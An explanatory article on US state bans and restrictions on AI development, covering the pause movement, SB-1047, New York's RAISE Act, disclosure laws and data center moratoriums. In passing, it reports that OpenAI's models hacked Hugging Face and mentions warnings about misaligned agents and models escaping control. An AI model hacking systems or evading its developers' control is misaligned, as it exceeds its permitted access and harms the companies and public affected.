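# State Bans on AI Development and Whom They Bind

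## What is a state ban on AI development, and why do pause campaigners want one?

A state ban on AI development is a US state law or order that forbids some part of making, releasing or using artificial intelligence, permanently or for a set period. Most state rules for AI developers are milder, such as requirements to publish safety plans or report accidents. By December 2026, no state appears to have enacted the most sweeping kind of ban, which would forbid training advanced AI in general, although states have forbidden particular uses and legislators have proposed going much further. The idea became prominent through a movement that since 2023 has asked for development of the most powerful systems to be paused, or at least slowed, and has so far obtained little from Congress.

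### Training, release and use

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step until its outputs improve. The developer releases the model by giving others access through a website or programming interface that the company controls, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Use is whatever people and businesses then do with it. Between training and release, the company's own staff often use the new model, sometimes for research towards the next one, though outsiders seldom see this.

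Campaigners worry mainly about frontier models, the most capable of their time, which are hard to train in secret because training them takes so much computation. Engineers roughly estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. A single specialized chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 9,500 years. Thirty thousand of them would take just under four months, in a building with the electricity supply of a small town. Few companies can pay for this, and those that can leave evidence in chip orders, power contracts and construction permits.

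Legislators have used computation and cost to decide which developers a law covers. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to produce. It would also have made cloud computing companies monitor their customers' AI development. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) in *The State of State AI Law*, the main complaint against such a compute threshold is that with time it may catch routine work while missing smaller models that reach dangerous abilities through more efficient training. The complaint is fair, because a regulator can use computation to find large training runs but can judge only roughly from it how dangerous the resulting model will be. Some later bills dropped the operation count and covered any developer that had spent $100 million in total on training.

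### Four kinds of restriction

A training ban forbids a developer to create a model, usually one above a compute threshold. It appeals to people who fear the model itself because it applies before the model exists. Once the weights exist, staff can use them and thieves can copy them, and after publication nobody can recall them. But the state must forbid the work before anyone can test whether the model is dangerous.

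A release ban lets a developer train a model but forbids releasing it, often only if the model poses a stated risk. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model in the state if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because the model already exists and can be tested, the state can act on evidence. But the company can still run the model internally, which is a serious gap for anyone whose main fear is AI that speeds up the company's own AI research.

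Use bans apply at the latest stage of a model's life cycle. They forbid one application, such as chatbot therapy or chatbots in children's toys, and leave the underlying model legal for all other uses. A developer may lose a market, but it doesn't have to change what it trains.

The data center moratorium is a temporary halt to permits for, or construction of, large data centers. It restricts buildings and says nothing of models. A developer can go on training in the data centers it already has, or in another state, and the halt also catches facilities that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Nor do its supporters necessarily want AI research to stop. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes the local votes against data centers in November 2026 mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. (Confusingly, "moratorium" is also the usual name for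 a quite different proposal, a federal halt to state AI laws.)

One law can combine several of these restrictions. The federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill, would suspend training and release of systems above 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### What the pause movement has asked for

The movement's first widely known text was an open letter of March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". This would be a temporary training ban, with a named model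 in place of a compute threshold. The signatories wanted to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and they asked governments to track large pools of computing power. They said they were not seeking a pause on AI development in general.

In October 2025 the same organization published a shorter and more drastic demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 70,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed "safely and controllably". The one-sentence statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition or how an inspector would recognize a forbidden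 training run, so a state legislator would have to decide both to turn it into a statute.

The next appeal came from employees of leading AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Its 1,386 signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development, but did not ask it to slow anything yet. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, added that such measures work only if countries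 take them together, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to start with a single American state.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident showed how a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he believed an extra year or two would now be well spent. His plan calls for outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does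 not mean halting model training", so he was not calling for a training ban. He did call on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, and said that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* But Musk expected that research itself would not slow and suggested that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. His suggestion would restrict the release of AI systems but not their training.

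President Donald Trump rejected the idea two days later. In posts that RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprints, he called the prospect of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and promised that nobody would stop AI or data centers during his term. In another post he wrote that the people who warn that AI will destroy the world and that data centers harm neighborhoods are the same people who earlier raised the alarm about climate change. He combines two complaints, but the reasons Landes gives for the local votes suggest that many opponents of data centers have no view on superintelligence.

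### Why campaigners look to the states

None of the four appeals mentions a state government. Their signatories addressed companies, national governments or the world, and much organized campaigning still does. ControlAI, a group that wants a prohibition on superintelligence, says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff. The argument for turning to state legislatures is largely about what to do while the federal government does nothing, and most people who have made it were defending state regulation of AI in general and did not have a ban in mind.

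Campaigners can point to inaction in Congress as a reason to seek state bans. By June 2026 federal legislation had stalled while states pressed ahead with rules on chatbots, AI in employment and the prevention of catastrophes, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). After the September appeals, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House had one working week left before it broke for the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers in November, but any bill they pass in 2027 will, unlike a state bill, need either the signature of a president who regards the danger as a hoax or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

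States can also act quickly. Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026) makes a common argument that states moved before Congress on consumer protection, car safety and labor law because they are closer to the public and can test safeguards in practice. SB-1047 went from introduction to the governor's desk within a year, but the governor vetoed it, and most ambitious bills also fail. Pluribus News reports a Future of Privacy Forum count that found only 9.5% of the 2025 state bills affecting private AI development and deployment passed. Sponsors have responded by writing narrower bills, so states are more likely to pass a use ban than a training ban. The November 2026 elections may have improved the odds somewhat. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and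 expect that states may move faster than Congress.

Geography gives campaigners another reason to seek a ban at the state level. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the industry's largest companies are based in California, which puts many of the relevant firms within one legislature's territory. Phillips-Robins and Singer add that laws in states this large tend to influence conduct elsewhere and can become national standards in practice. This is probably the campaigners' best argument, but it is weaker for a training ban than for other rules, because a company can train its models in a data center outside the state where it has its headquarters.

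State legislators have been cautious about drawing that conclusion. On September 4, 2026, the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state frontier AI laws issued a joint appeal, Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the companies to work together on it.

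Opponents reply that a national industry needs national rules. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argues that contradictory state laws burden interstate commerce and make compliance harder, and that Congress has clear authority over technologies that operate across state lines. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, a Republican and a computer scientist, accepts that AI needs regulation but says the job belongs to Congress, according to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban*. *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating*, from New York University's CSMaP, defends state action. It agrees that companies find uniform laws easier to follow, but objects to removing state rules when Congress offers nothing in their place.

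The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is weaker against bans than against ordinary regulation. Filling in fifty different reporting forms is a nuisance, but a company can obey fifty bans by following the strictest. The remaining question is who decides. If California banned a training run and the developer obeyed everywhere, Californians would have decided for people in Texas and Ohio, who had no vote on it.

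### What the Constitution lets a state do

States can regulate dangerous things without permission from Congress. The federal government has only the powers that the US Constitution grants it, while each state keeps a general power, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. In 1905, in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the Supreme Court relied on that power to uphold a state law that let cities require smallpox vaccination. A legislature that believed a certain kind of AI endangered the public could rely on the same power, but its law would still have to respect the Constitution's limits on all state laws, including the protection of free speech and the restraints on interference with interstate trade.

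Federal law can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Under Article VI of the Constitution, a state rule gives way if it conflicts with a valid act of Congress or if Congress has lawfully reserved the subject for federal law. An act is valid only if Congress is using one of its own powers, but its power over interstate commerce almost certainly covers making and selling frontier models. Congress could therefore override most state bans if it chose. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to suspend state AI regulation.

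A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone within its scope. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials. It can bind private companies or displace a state's law only as far as the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power. Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes. The order does not repeal those regulations, which stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress displaces them.

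Governors face a similar constraint. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that an order on AI that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 sped up a California statute that already called for independent oversight of AI companies. The order did not create a new prohibition. To stop something by order, a governor would need an existing power, such as authority over permits or emergency powers, and the next governor could withdraw the order. Such powers might allow a pause in data center permits, but a lasting ban on AI training would almost certainly need a vote by the legislature or, in states that allow it, such as California, by the public.

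## What have states actually banned so far?

No state has banned training advanced AI in general. As of December 2026, no state legislator appears to have filed a bill to forbid superintelligence outright, as the federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. People who violated the federal act would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. States have come closest with release bans. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York enacted one in December 2025 and repealed it 14 weeks later. The remaining frontier AI laws require companies to publish plans and report dangers, while the prohibitions now in force apply to particular purposes and uses.

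Evidence from some of the most active states supports this. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia, listed four enacted measures on AI developers in August: New York's original act and its amendment, an Illinois safety law, and a Virginia measure on organizations that verify AI systems. None bans training in general. The tracker leaves out 45 states, though, and legislators in many places can already file bills for sessions that open in January 2027, so a training ban may still appear.

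### California's vetoed release ban

California's SB-1047 passed both chambers at the end of August 2024. The final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to models above set thresholds. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. The same duties applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data). The bill did not let California refuse permission to train. The closest it came to limiting training was a duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

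The prohibition applied after training. A developer could not release a model, or use it for much beyond training and evaluating it, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

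The restriction on use would have limited internal research with such a model, which a ban on release alone would allow. For example, a developer probably could not have used the model to help design its successor.

The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, those limits would be $50 million and $150 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop.

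Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to selecting models by cost and computation, which he thought could miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He did not object to a release ban as such. His criticisms of the duties the bill attached to every large model are reasonable, but they barely apply to the release ban, which covered only models that posed an unreasonable risk. His point about smaller models is, if anything, a reason to extend the ban. Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

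### New York's 14-week release ban

As New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) forbade large developers to deploy any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, developing and testing it, so the ban also covered some internal use. If a criminal misused the model, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The attorney general could seek $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones, and an injunction.

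Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). But she signed on condition that lawmakers amend it in the new year, a common arrangement in New York known as a chapter amendment. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) received in January, replaced the entire original article with one that has no release ban. Hochul signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

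On a literal reading, New York had a release ban in force for about a week, though nobody appears to have enforced it. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, about March 19. The amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the original date.

One sentence in the final act still resembles a training ban. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless the company has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The act gives the regulator no power to reject a statement because the model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of what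 it owes. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

### A 3356 and the forbidden systems

Another New York bill would have stopped some systems from being built at all. The New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025), which Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced in January 2025, would forbid anyone in the state to develop or operate five kinds of AI system:

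- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behavior in harmful ways
- systems that inflict physical or emotional harm without a law enforcement or self-defense purpose
- systems that predict what people will do and act on the prediction in ways that unjustifiably infringe their liberty or interests
- systems that obtain or spread private data unlawfully
- autonomous weapons without meaningful human control

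New York's secretary of state could order a developer to stop work on such a system, and the developer would have to stop before asking for a hearing. An employee or director who knowingly operated one would commit a class D felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The sponsors argue, as pause campaigners do, that the state has to prevent the code from being created because once it exists, people outside the state's jurisdiction can get hold of it.

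The bill also lists many more "high-risk" systems that would require a license to operate, such as those that diagnose patients, steer vehicles or affect credit scores. The secretary could refuse a license because of the applicant's ethics, experience or character. Licensees would need written consent before putting a modified or upgraded version into use, though they would normally have approval if the secretary did not respond within 30 business days.

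This kind of ban is hard to apply to a frontier model. The bill has no compute threshold and defines the forbidden systems by what they do, but a developer cannot know beforehand everything a general-purpose model will do. The prohibition also applies whether or not the forbidden function is the system's main one. A strict official could decide that a chatbot that sometimes distresses its users inflicts emotional harm, which would mean most of the industry is working on prohibited systems. A lenient official might never apply the bill to frontier training.

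The bill has made little progress. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* shows an earlier version before the Assembly's science and technology committee in the 2023–24 session. LegiList's *A 3356* shows the present bill in the same committee, with no action after January 7, 2026. New York's lawmakers have since finished their 2026 session. Bills that have not passed lapse when the two-year term ends this month, so Vanel would have to reintroduce his in January.

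### What the surviving laws require

Newsom signed California's SB-53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB-1047. SB-53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. That act and the final RAISE Act take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

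The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's original act used a company's spending on training instead of its revenue. Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train a frontier model and escape the heavier duties.

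A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model it releases. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. In California and New York, the developer must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models.

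The laws differ mostly in strictness. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the first two. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York at $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois has the same caps as New York and also requires audits by outside firms from 2028. The Illinois law reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities such as Chicago cannot pass their own rules.

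The New York bill that passed in June 2025 did not require an annual audit, although Cooley lists one among the provisions that the 2026 amendment removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the audit in the bill as introduced, so the sponsors had apparently dropped it before the vote.

None of these laws directly forbids a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A company could publish an assessment that its new model posed a catastrophic risk, release the model the same day, and still satisfy the reporting rules. The laws do require a large developer to follow the framework it has published, so it can't legally release a model that its framework commits it to withhold as too risky. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it. In New York, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.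 A company that broke its commitment instead would face a penalty of at most $1 million for the first violation, which is small compared with the income from a successful frontier model.

### Forbidden purposes and uses

Texas has the broadest prohibitions in force. Its Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and forbids companies to develop or deploy AI for certain purposes. According to the National Law Review, these include intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes, unlawfully discriminating against a protected group, and holding sexually explicit conversations while posing as a child. The act also forbids AI meant to violate people's constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, but only if that is the developer's sole intent. A violation that the company cannot cure carries a fine of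 up to $200,000, plus daily fines if it continues.

The Texas law covers development as well as deployment, so it is formally a training ban, but it has almost no effect on frontier training because liability depends on intent. A company that builds a general-purpose image generator does not have the sole intent of producing illegal images, even if it knows that some customers will try to make them. The act also protects a developer from liability when someone else uses its system for a prohibited purpose.

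Bans on AI therapy depend on what a product does, regardless of why it was built. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor Pritzker signed in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. Other states restrict only how AI products are presented. The National Law Review describes a California law against AI products that falsely imply a health care license, and an Oregon law that keeps medical professional titles out of their names. A company can comply with such laws by changing its marketing and continue to sell the same chatbot.

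Legislators have found it harder to ban chatbots for children. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, AB 1064, to keep children away from companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or partner) that could foreseeably cause certain harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might stop minors from using such tools at all. According to Steptoe, an Illinois bill against manipulative features in companion chatbots also failed.

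A New York bill would impose a five-year moratorium on toys with chatbots in them, but it does not appear to have become law. Of all the use bans, it most resembles what pause campaigners want for frontier models, because it would halt a whole class of product for a fixed time.

| Measure | What it forbids | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB-1047 | Releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
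| New York RAISE Act, original | Deploying a model | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models, plus an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million | Signed December 2025, repealed March 2026 |
| New York A 3356 | Developing or operating five kinds of system; operating high-risk systems without a license | What the system does | Felony conviction, plus the money earned or the damage caused, whichever is greater | In committee; lapses this month |
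| California SB-53 | Failing to publish or report; breaking one's own framework | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final | As SB-53, plus operating without a disclosure statement | As SB-53 | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing a statement | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
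| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As SB-53, plus skipping an outside audit from 2028 | As SB-53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developing or deploying AI for listed harmful purposes | The developer's or deployer's intent | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot cure, plus daily fines | In force since January 2026 |
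| Illinois therapy law | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional | The service offered | $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |

### Why prohibition gave way to disclosure

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a release ban, and each time the governor stopped it after heavy lobbying by AI companies. The failure of these bans is therefore better evidence of the governors' positions than of what a majority of legislators would support. A new release ban would probably need a governor who wanted it, or enough votes to override a veto.

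The argument for the governors' position is that states knew too little to prohibit anything sensibly. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. The working group that advised California after his veto stressed transparency and independent risk assessment, according to MultiState, and recommended outside audits. SB-53 and the final RAISE Act adopted transparency requirements but not audits, so both state governments still depend largely on what companies choose to tell them about their own models. Illinois followed the working group's advice more closely.

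A release ban is also hard to enforce before anything has gone wrong, much harder than a requirement to publish a report. Neither SB-1047 nor the original RAISE Act set a probability above which a risk became unreasonable, or named a test that a model had to pass. The developer would have made the first judgment, and an attorney general who disagreed would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable before any disaster had happened. Under SB-1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to consider, among other things, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of its competitors. That comparison would have helped to identify a careless company, but not a risk that the whole industry was taking.

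Once California had a disclosure law, other states had good reason to copy it. Companies could comply in several states with much the same paperwork, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of rules. Pressure from Washington also pushed states toward disclosure laws. The White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws the same month Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, though it also opposed Utah's HB 286, itself a transparency bill. Colorado also retreated from broad AI rules. It passed the first general state AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with narrower rules on automated decisions.

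Use bans avoid most of these difficulties. A legislator can point to a teenager whom a chatbot has already harmed, and doesn't need to forecast what a future model might do. The forbidden act is easy to describe, and an existing agency can often police it, such as the department that licenses therapists in Illinois. Many of the purposes for which Texas bans AI were already illegal. Frontier developers also have less reason to fight a use ban, because it closes one market without restricting their research.

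The disclosure laws could still lead back to stronger rules. From January 2028, New York's new AI office must report each year on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the law. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to require outside verification that developers comply with the RAISE Act. The bill is in committee (Smith Moses, 2026), and unless it passes this month, he too will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

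## What do state moratoriums on data centers stop?

A state data center moratorium stops builders from getting an approval they need for a new large data center, usually an environmental permit. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, and the governors of Texas and Oregon soon ordered their own pauses. These orders come closer than any other state restriction in force to limiting the computing power available to frontier developers, although the governors acted because of concerns about electricity and water.

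### The approvals a state can withhold

A company building a large data center normally needs local zoning approval and a connection to the electricity grid. It usually also needs state permits for the exhaust from its backup generators and for the water it draws or discharges. A state can hold up the project by withholding any one of these.

On September 8, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek stopped state agencies from selling or leasing state land for data centers. Her office said at the time that the state lacked the authority to impose a statewide moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). A month later, she told environmental regulators to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Most of the largest data centers need those permits, even on private land, so KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands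 Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) describes the directive as a pause on most data center development in the state. An applicant who meets all the existing rules might still ask a court whether the agency can delay the application.

Texas has restricted new data centers through their access to the grid. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid and said that no project could move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* explains that the order does not affect data centers already operating. A company that generated all its own power might not need a grid connection.

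Most moratoriums apply only to data centers whose electricity demand exceeds a set number of megawatts. Twenty-five megawatts is roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Limits of 20 to 25 megawatts are common because they exempt what the public thinks of as a normal data center but cover the much larger "hyperscale" sites, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The article also reports complaints that these limits have no clear technical basis and that demand is difficult to measure.

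### New York's order and the unsigned bill

New York has two moratoriums, only one of which has legal force. Both chambers passed the first, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, 2026. The Senate vote was 43 to 17, according to the roll call in PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*. Supporters had wanted a three-year ban, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise in WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

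New York's bill would stop the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. It exempts projects already under construction and the renewal or modification of existing permits, and it does not affect approvals from other state agencies, local governments or federal agencies, according to the National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. The department would have 18 months to report on the industry's environmental effects, so the pause could end six months before the report is due.

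Governor Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill. On July 14 she issued Executive Order No. 62, which requires the same department to hold applications for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. According to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, the order covers expansions as well as new buildings, but not applications that the department had already judged complete. It applies only to discretionary permits, which officials may refuse on their own judgment, and does not affect local permits.

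The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Its examples of research are quantum computing, biomedical research, universities and Empire AI, the state's AI research consortium, but the list is not exhaustive. A company might therefore argue that a data center it used only to train experimental models was a research facility.

Hochul's order is stricter than the bill in two respects, though it is usually called the weaker of the two and its higher size limit lets more projects through. The order holds up expansions, while the bill would allow modifications to existing permits. The order also has no fixed end date. It runs until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center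 permitting* (2026). Assembly member Anna Kelles, who wrote the original moratorium proposal, welcomed that condition in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*.

New York's executive order pausing DEC permits for data centers could delay a good deal of construction. By May 2026, requests to power data centers from the state's grid totaled nearly 12,000 megawatts, more than 8,000 of which were requested in 2025 alone, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Many such projects are never built. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* reports that the order would probably delay a 500-megawatt data center in Genesee County.

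Some news reports have confused the order with the bill. In August, Jefferson Public Radio's *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (2026) described New York's moratorium as covering data centers of 20 megawatts or more, which is the threshold in the unsigned bill.

Hochul had not acted on the bill by November 23 and has until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She could also ask for amendments, as she did with the RAISE Act. If she does nothing, the bill will probably die, because a New York bill that reaches the governor after the legislature adjourns fails unless she signs it within 30 days, according to Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026).

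The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul signs first statewide data center moratorium in the U.S*, thought the order made a veto likely, but Heastie said in July that Hochul had told him she wanted to keep negotiating. In May she was not considering a full moratorium, but by autumn she was campaigning on one. On November 24 she signed a use ban into law, the five-year moratorium on toys containing chatbots, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

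### Proposals in other states

Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers before New York's acted, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Legislators in 15 states proposed moratoriums in the year to August, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Jefferson Public Radio. Four Oregon legislators plan to propose a three-year moratorium when their session opens in January.

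New Mexico may be the next state to act. Its legislators are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months, and a few Democrats want to ban data centers outright. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause large new projects by executive order on her first day in office. When the sponsors first proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). That changed after an election season in which voters argued about Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre site in southern New Mexico that will supply computing to Oracle and OpenAI.

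| Measure | What the state withholds | Projects covered | Duration | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | Discretionary environmental permits | New or expanding data centers of 50 megawatts or more, without a complete application | Until the environmental review ends, perhaps a year | In force since July |
| New York bill | Environmental permits | New data centers of 20 megawatts or more, not yet under construction | One year | Awaiting the governor's decision |
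| Oregon directives | State land; air and water permits | New data centers on state land; new or expanding data centers that need the permits | Until July 2027 | Issued September and October |
| Texas directive | Connection to the main grid | Data centers waiting to connect | Until the audit ends | Issued August |
| Maine bill | Approval of large projects | Large data centers | 18 months | Vetoed April |
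| New Mexico proposals | Not settled | New large data centers | Perhaps 18 months | In drafting |

### The local votes of November 2026

Towns and counties have gone further than states. On November 3, voters in ten states chose the more restrictive outcome in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to the National Law Review. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of some industrial projects. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported at least 33 restrictive results, but it was written before the count was complete. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports a Ballotpedia tally for the whole year, in which 46 of the 47 measures decided by November 4 went against data centers.

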